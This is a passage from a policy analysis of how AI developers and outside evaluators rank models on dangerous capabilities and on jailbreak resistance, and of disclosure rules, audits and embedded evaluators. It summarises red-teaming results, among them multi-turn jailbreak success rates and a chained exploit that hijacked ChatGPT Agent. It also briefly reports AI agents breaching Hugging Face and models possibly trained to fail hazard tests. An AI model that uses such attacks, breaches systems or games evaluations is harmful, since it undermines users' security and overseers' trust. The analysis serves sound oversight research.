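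This helps explain why outsiders publish so many safeguard rankings. It also means that a developer who dislikes a hazard ranking does not have to object in public, because it can decline to provide the version needed for a fair ranking.

### Technical objections

Test settings can move a model a long way up or down a ranking. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's study of 15 models, compared attacks that use a single message with attacks that continue over several. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was more than 54 percentage points higher in the longer attacks, while all three of Amazon's models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of longer attacks by 45 points. A developer would have good grounds to complain if its model were tested with reasoning off.

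Even FAR.AI used different settings for different models. In the opening round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort and the other two at high. If more reasoning generally makes models harder to break, as it did for Grok, these settings put the two top-ranked models at a disadvantage.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends making comparisons more reliable by prompting models consistently, repeating runs with varied wording, and testing models at comparable stages of development. An evaluator could also publish two results for each model, one at common settings and one at settings the developer chose within a fixed budget. If the models rank in the same order on both, a complaint about settings is much weaker.

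Refusals cause a worse problem for hazard rankings, because a model with strong safeguards can look incapable. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) ranks models on how well they trigger a software flaw without a description of it and how well they repair one. It counts refusals as failures. In the table of 5 November, GPT-6 Astra came 45th of 48 with 41%, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol came second with 78%. Astra spent about four minutes on each task and Sol about twelve, which suggests that Astra often refused or gave up early. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in its ordinary form and 75% in an entry labelled "CVP". Anybody who took this for a hazard ranking would conclude that Astra was one of the least dangerous models on the list, although OpenAI thought it might have Critical cyber capabilities.

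Vals AI's rule of counting refusals as failures makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing from a model that refuses to look for bugs. A regulator needs refusals counted separately. If a model refuses 50 of 100 tasks and solves 41 of the rest, it scores 41%, but it could have solved anywhere from 41 to 91 if it had tried them all. Vals AI publishes refusal counts, so readers can see which scores to distrust. Testing with safeguards off would narrow the range of possible scores, if the developer allowed it.

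Chance makes many places meaningless. CyberBench has 116 tasks. If each model tried each task once, a score of 78% would have a standard error of about

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 116) ≈ 3.8 points,

and the difference between two such scores one of about 5.4 points. The top ten models are within 6.7 points of each other. A task-by-task comparison might separate some of them.

Scale AI handles close scores better in Fortress, its ranking of safeguards. It gives each score a margin of error of roughly two to four points and lets models share a place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 tied for first for giving the fewest harmful answers, though Claude refused 21% of the harmless prompts and o3 only 7%.

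To guard against leaked test items, Vals AI uses flaws that became known after the period CyberGym covers, and Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private. But Vals AI's flaws will no longer be new by the next training run, and outsiders cannot check the quality of Scale AI's private prompts. An evaluator can at least publish a sample of its questions and regularly replace the rest.

Companies also disagree about what counts as harm. Scale AI acknowledged this in an older ranking, which it retired in January 2025. *Adversarial Robustness* describes restricting the prompts to harms that nearly every developer would want to block. This approach works for topics like nerve gas but much less well for political speech.

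The objection that a ranking helps attackers is stronger for safeguards than for capability. FAR.AI's announcement tells everyone that Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four to break and that $24 was enough in cybersecurity. A criminal who reads it knows where to start. Yet an attacker can find a weak model by trying several, while a hospital choosing a supplier probably won't run 1,500 attacks first. Timm and colleagues gave the affected developers full transcripts in private and published only shortened ones. An evaluator could also wait for repairs before naming the weakest model, but this depends on having somewhere to report the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.)

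A public hazard ranking might also encourage developers to build more dangerous models, because engineers like to win and a leaderboard for exploit-writing gives them a target. Developers that already compare their CyberGym scores in public are less credible when they make this argument, but it could still be true. An evaluator can weaken the incentive by reporting only that a model has crossed a level of concern, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, or by listing models alphabetically within broad bands. Both approaches omit detail that readers may want, especially when two models in one band differ a lot. Showing the safeguard score beside the hazard score would also help, because a developer couldn't claim first place without revealing how well it protects the model.

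So careful evaluators can answer most of these objections by spending some money or giving up some detail. They depend on the developer only for a version of the model without safeguards.

### What each explanation predicts

Developers might report scores selectively because of how customers and regulators will use them, but they might also make similar choices because tests stop distinguishing between models and scores are hard to compare. If developers are responding to incentives, they would advertise cyber scores more than biology scores, and the results they omit would cluster near capability thresholds. If the reasons are technical, they would replace tests in any subject with harder ones once models approach the maximum score.

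The prediction about cyber and biology scores is correct, but it is weak evidence of developers' motives. A developer might prefer to publicise cyber results because they are easier to check, or might worry that biology results would inform terrorists. Anthropic's decision to leave its scores on known biological weapons out of the text of its June launch post is stronger evidence. The system card reported those tests, and terrorists can read it as easily as the post, so the omission protected nobody. Anthropic more likely expected the scores to bore customers or put them off.

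The evidence about thresholds is mixed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when the latest persuasion rating was one level below High, which fits the incentive explanation. But it also scored its biology model using the method that gave the more alarming result, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. A company hiding results near thresholds would have done neither.

The technical explanation fits the cases where developers replaced a test. OpenAI published an audit when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, and it rewrote ProtocolQA to be harder. The Frontier Model Forum says developers typically write harder variants or find new tasks when a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. The explanation fits persuasion less well, because OpenAI did not replace its persuasion test with another regular score.

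These examples are hard to interpret because tests tend to saturate at around the same point that models become dangerous. A model that nearly matches experts on a biology test is close to the top of the scale and may also be close to a danger threshold. Separating the explanations would require cases where only one of these is true.

| Observation | If incentives drive reporting | If technical limits drive it |
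|---|---|---|
| A result is near a threshold, but the test has room for higher scores | Developers drop the test more often than others | They drop it no more often than others |
| A test is saturated, but far from any threshold | Developers may keep it if the score still sells | They replace it with a harder one |
| Cyber and biology tests are equally reliable | Developers promote the cyber results | They promote both alike |
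| An outside ranking has a flaw | Developers complain if it cost them a good place | They complain wherever they placed |

Researchers could test the prediction about thresholds by counting how many dropped tests had results near one. Suppose 30% of all unsaturated tests have a result near a threshold, and developers later drop 20 unsaturated tests for unrelated reasons. About six of those 20 should be near a threshold, and the probability of twelve or more is only about 1 in 200. Researchers would have to define "near" before looking at which tests had disappeared, and check whether any had just been renamed.

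Developers' reactions to rankings could be more revealing, but few are on record. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's comments on FAR.AI's leaderboard fit the incentive explanation, while Anthropic's warning about its own tests of OpenAI's models fits the technical one. A much better test would be for one evaluator to rank the same models on hazard and on safeguards, using the same settings and methods. Noise, leaked questions and unequal effort would then affect both rankings. If a developer at the top of both disputed only the hazard ranking, technical objections would hardly explain the difference.

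## Disclosure rules that would change the incentives

If developers report hazard scores selectively because customers and regulators draw opposite conclusions from them, a disclosure rule could take away some of their choices about what to publish. It could also make a high score cost them less. Five kinds of rule would do this to different degrees:

| Rule | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | What a developer can still influence | What the public loses |
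|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory publication on common tests | An independent body | Everyone | Which copy of the model it submits, and how it trains for the test | Attention to hazards outside the common tests |
| A fixed reporting template | The developer, or an evaluator it chooses | Everyone | Which tests it runs, and how hard it tries | Details that could help attackers |
| Threshold results without scores | Usually the developer | The public sees only "crossed" or "not crossed" | Where the threshold lies, and how it judges close cases | Any idea of how close the model is, or which model leads |
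| Confidential scores with a public summary | Government or outside auditors, sometimes using the developer's results | Officials or auditors see the scores, and the public sees a summary | Access and redactions | The evidence behind the summary |
| Paired hazard and safeguard scores | The developer, or an evaluator with a version that has no safeguards | Everyone | How hard testers attack the safeguards | Some secrecy about which dangerous models are easy to misuse |

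By December 2026 developers had put parts of several into practice, mostly by choice.

### Common tests

Requiring developers to publish their scores on common tests would limit their choices the most, because they could no longer withhold results or pick tests that make them look good. But customers and regulators would react to high scores as they do now, so high-scoring developers would still have reasons to resist being ranked.

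California's SB 53 sets no common test. The US government's classified cyber tests are voluntary, and developers who take them have no duty to publish the results. The closest precedent is the joint exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in summer 2025, but it covered models' behaviour and safeguards, not their ability to cause harm.

Results that are already public would make a poor substitute. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of many kinds. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 51.9% of cases. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. When developers and outsiders had both reported on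 the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings and developers gave none.

Someone would therefore have to run the common tests again. A developer could still lower its score by training the model to do badly on the subjects they cover. This would make the public safer if the model lost the dangerous ability, but the ranking would be misleading if the model had only learned to fail those questions. The testing body would need new or secret questions to tell which had happened.

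### Templates

A reporting template lets developers choose their tests but specifies what they must explain about them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on STREAM, their checklist for chemical and biological tests, and turned it into a three-page form. Some of its questions are hard to answer with promotional language, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and how well the developer expects models to perform in the near future. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body such as AISI and publish that body's statement instead.

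*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar form for the circumstances of an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The researchers graded 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested but only 0.35 for access. The average for the choice and payment of evaluators was 0.15, because only three reports contained even minimal information. Reporting was inconsistent even within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents having overall averages from 0.56 to 1.44.

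Silence can benefit a developer partly because readers don't know whether there is a result to hide. A template could reduce this doubt if developers had to list every test they had run. But STREAM applies to each test separately, so a developer can fill in the form perfectly for three tests and leave out a fourth.

Like STREAM, audit cards assess only the reporting, so neither guarantees a sound test. Under the audit card grading, a report would get full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and justified the lack of review. A developer could also complete the STREAM form for a test of 20 easy questions. An expert would notice how few questions there were and discount the result, but a customer might see only a completed form. Templates therefore help most when outside experts read the completed forms and publish what they find.

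STREAM and audit cards are both voluntary. Reuel and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most reporting formats remained proposals, and that new forms duplicate work evaluators already do for system cards. Their system fills in its cards automatically from public sources, which removes the paperwork but can't supply information that was never published. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

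### Thresholds without scores

Bowen and colleagues would require developers, at a minimum, to say whether a model has exceeded a preset dangerous capability threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. They consider it more transparent to publish raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1.

If developers report only whether a model has crossed a threshold, regulators still get a warning. Customers can't rank two models that have both crossed it, so neither developer can advertise a narrow lead. The rule might even lead developers to publish more than it requires. Once a developer has admitted crossing the threshold, a regulator that cares only about the threshold learns nothing more from the exact score. The score then matters mainly to customers, and developers with good scores have a reason to publish them.

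The weakness is that the developer usually decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated AI research, which METR reviewed using a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

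One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

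Both ranges include values above and below 2, so neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" would describe the evidence well. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the line. A reader who had only the company's verdict would not know that the result was close and could not judge who was right.

### Confidential reports to government

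A developer could instead give its scores to officials in confidence. In the worked example of a developer with two audiences, the developer loses as much on average this way as under a public ranking, because the regulator still imposes its penalty. In practice, confidential disclosure would have some appeal to developers, since rivals would not see the score and plaintiffs would find it harder to use.

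*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers that share their own. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but it would also let developers see that they were behind, which Shevlane and colleagues feared would lead them to sacrifice safety.

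Confidential reporting works only if the government can use what it receives. Kolt and colleagues say officials must be able to keep the information secure and understand it, have the resources and legal authority to act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially.

US officials have shown some of the technical skill a government would need to judge hazard scores. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. Its staff found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let somebody control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The exercise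 tested a product's security rather than a model's ability to cause harm, but some of the same expertise applies to both.

The government's authority and independence are more doubtful. The June 2026 executive order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so an official who saw an alarming score would have to rely on persuasion or other laws. After the administration's dispute with Anthropic, a company might also fear that officials would use its scores against it.

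If the public never sees the results, it also can't hold officials to account for ignoring a very high score. A useful public summary would at least state that a review took place and whether it changed the release.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent auditors, instead of officials, could examine confidential evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors give their full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and their conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

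The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. To stop audits from becoming a formality, the researchers want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

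In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing could not have prevented incidents such as the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

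Anthropic was the first developer to grant this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

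Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Of the evaluators Anthropic named, SecureBio does the work most relevant to hazard scores, and Anthropic has kept the most control over that work. This control may be temporary, because Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It may also be a sensible precaution with information about weapons.

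OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The article quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These assessments are therefore unlikely to show how much harm a customer could do with the model.

Apollo sent six people for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has reason to be careful about formal statements, since California sued the company around the same time over incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's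 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge.

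METR's review of Anthropic's research speed, which ran from August to October and was separate from the embedded programme, is an early indication of how much evidence the public will see. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

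His reasons are plausible, and they would also apply to almost anything a competitor might find useful. Still, METR was able to publish its conclusion that the public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an investor could welcome faster progress while a regulator worried about it.

### Paired scores and a smaller penalty

Common tests, templates and confidential reviews do not make a high hazard score any less damaging to a developer. Publishing a safeguard score beside it could reduce the damage, because a regulator would have some reason to treat a well-protected model more leniently.

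Bowen and colleagues propose that developers publish both scores, including how the safeguards hold up under attack, and give government institutes versions of their models without safeguards so the institutes can check the claims. To show how regulators might use the scores, the researchers set two arbitrary limits, 60% for correct answers to chemistry questions and 20% for compliance with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o exceeded both limits, while its o1 model exceeded only the first. They therefore judged that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers as long as nobody stole its weights.

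The worked example shows roughly how lenient a regulator would have to be. A developer gains 10 times the score that readers believe it has, and loses 7 if that believed score is 0.6 or more. In the equilibrium with withheld scores, readers estimate a silent developer's score at m ≈ 0.494. Let k be the penalty divided by 10, and suppose verified safeguards reduce k equally for every developer.

A developer with a score s of at least 0.6 gets 10(s − k) by publishing and 10m by staying silent, so it publishes if s is greater than m + k. At the original penalty, k is 0.7 and m + k is about 1.19, which is higher than any possible score. A small cut in the penalty therefore changes nothing, because even a developer with a perfect score stays silent until the penalty falls to about 5.06.

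Below that, the silent developers are those with scores from 0 to m and from 0.6 to m + k. Readers are right on average if

[m² + (m + k)² − 0.36] / 2 = m(2m + k − 0.6)

2m² − 1.2m + 0.36 − k² = 0

m = 0.3 ± √(8k² − 1.44) / 4.

The square root exists only if 8k² is at least 1.44, so k must be at least about 0.424. If the penalty is below about 4.24, no estimate of the silent developers' scores can be right on average, so there is no equilibrium in which developers withhold scores, and only full disclosure remains. Readers can then assume that any silent developer has the worst possible score, 0, and every developer does at least as well by publishing.

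At a penalty of 4.5, taking the larger solution for m, developers publish scores between about 0.41 and 0.6 and scores above 0.86. They withhold about 66% of all results, compared with 89% at the original penalty. As the penalty falls past 4.24, the share withheld drops abruptly from about 42% to zero, because unravelling resumes once enough high scorers publish.

The gains, the penalty and the regulator's limit are all invented, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect. They suggest that a regulator could get developers to disclose, without a law forcing them to publish, by offering enough leniency for safeguards it had verified. Most developers would still prefer the old arrangement. With a penalty of 4, their average payoff is 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, compared with 5.0 when they could withhold scores. Only those scoring above about 0.89 would be better off, so the developers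 most likely to support such a rule are those with very capable, well-protected models.

The leniency is justified only while the safeguards work, but a published hazard score remains public after they fail. Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 three days after launch because of a reported jailbreak. Suppose verified safeguards reduce the penalty to 4, but it returns to the full 7 if they fail. If they fail with probability q, the expected penalty is 4 + 3q, which exceeds 4.24 once q is more than about 8%. If developers think failure is more likely than that, they could again be better off withholding scores.

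A regulator would therefore have to repeat the attacks after each important change to a model or its safeguards, and publish the date beside the score. It should also give no credit for safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.
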